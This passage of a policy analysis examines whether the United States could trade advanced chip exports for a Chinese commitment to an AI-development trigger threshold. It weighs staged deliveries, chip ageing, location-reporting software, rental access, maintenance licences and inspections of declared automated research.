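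Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has advised against linking chip exports to AI talks. He told the news agency AFP in May that discussing chip exports in separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere" for talks on AI (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). The record fits his advice fairly well, since the 2024 talks included chips and achieved little, while the 2026 talks left them out and produced an incident channel. But the governments had also changed what they wanted, and an incident channel requires very little of either. Separate meetings would help most with agreements that are good for both sides on their own. A trigger that binds one state much sooner than the other may need a concession on another issue, such as chip exports.

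Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the AI dialogue for the United States, and the Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the November chip rule. He could therefore link chip controls to the AI talks even if the two are discussed in separate meetings.

No American or Chinese official is known to have publicly offered looser chip controls in exchange for a trigger definition. China's demand in Geneva comes closest, but it concerned AI safety in general, and the public knows of it only through former American officials. Researchers have gone further by proposing an international agency that would let only certified countries import advanced chips.

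### Chips that cannot be recalled

The main objection to such a trade is that the two sides would fulfill their parts at different times. Once Nvidia delivered chips to a Chinese laboratory, the United States could not get them back. China would promise in return to stop at some future threshold, and it could break that promise when it got there. This is Powell's commitment problem again, and trading chips for the promise would make it worse, because the chips would help China race if it broke the promise.

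Beijing has a similar worry. If Chinese companies went back to American chips and Washington then stopped the supply, Chinese chipmakers would have lost customers and time they could not easily recover. Early in Trump's second term, the United States banned exports even of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules.

Staged deliveries would reduce the risk for both states. Suppose the United States sold 100,000 chips in ten equal batches, delivering each one only after inspectors confirmed that China was meeting its obligations. If China stopped cooperating after the third batch, it would keep 30,000 chips and lose the other 70,000. But Washington would have nothing left to withhold after the tenth batch, so some batches would have to wait until after the trigger fired, and nobody can know that date in advance. Late deliveries would also add hardware during a pause,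 which in Gan's model makes secret research faster and the pause harder to sustain.

Chip ageing helps with this problem. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, a cluster big enough for one today would supply only a fifth of the compute needed a year later, and a twenty-fifth after two years. A state that wanted to stay at the frontier would need new deliveries. But older chips would still be useful for running research agents, so ageing protects a compute trigger better than one based on automated research.

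Location checks are becoming more practical. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and perhaps infeasible. But at the end of November, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report its processors' locations. In a linked deal, such software could show whether chips sold to a declared Chinese data centre had moved to a secret one. It would not show what the chips were computing, and Beijing would have to accept having software in its data centres that reported to American auditors.

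The United States could instead let Chinese companies rent chips in third countries, using the case-by-case licences in the November rule. The chips' owner could cut off access within hours if China broke its promise. But a company could copy any model it had trained on the chips to China before the cut-off, and if rented chips supplied a quarter of China's compute, losing them would set China back only about three months. The threat would be weak unless Washington first let China become more dependent on rented chips, a dependence China is trying to reduce.

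Maintenance is another concession the United States could withdraw. Under the revised Match Act, foreign companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML would need American permission to service restricted chipmaking machines already in China. Washington could grant that permission a year at a time while China complied. But the machines would keep producing chips in the meantime, and those chips would stay in China.

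The parties could also exchange chips for information instead of a promise. Before each batch was delivered, China would declare how much of the research at its main laboratories was led by AI and let inspectors check the declaration. Neither side could take back what it had handed over, so neither would have to trust the other for long. The United States would get the Chinese automation figures it lacks, but no guarantee that China would stop at the threshold.
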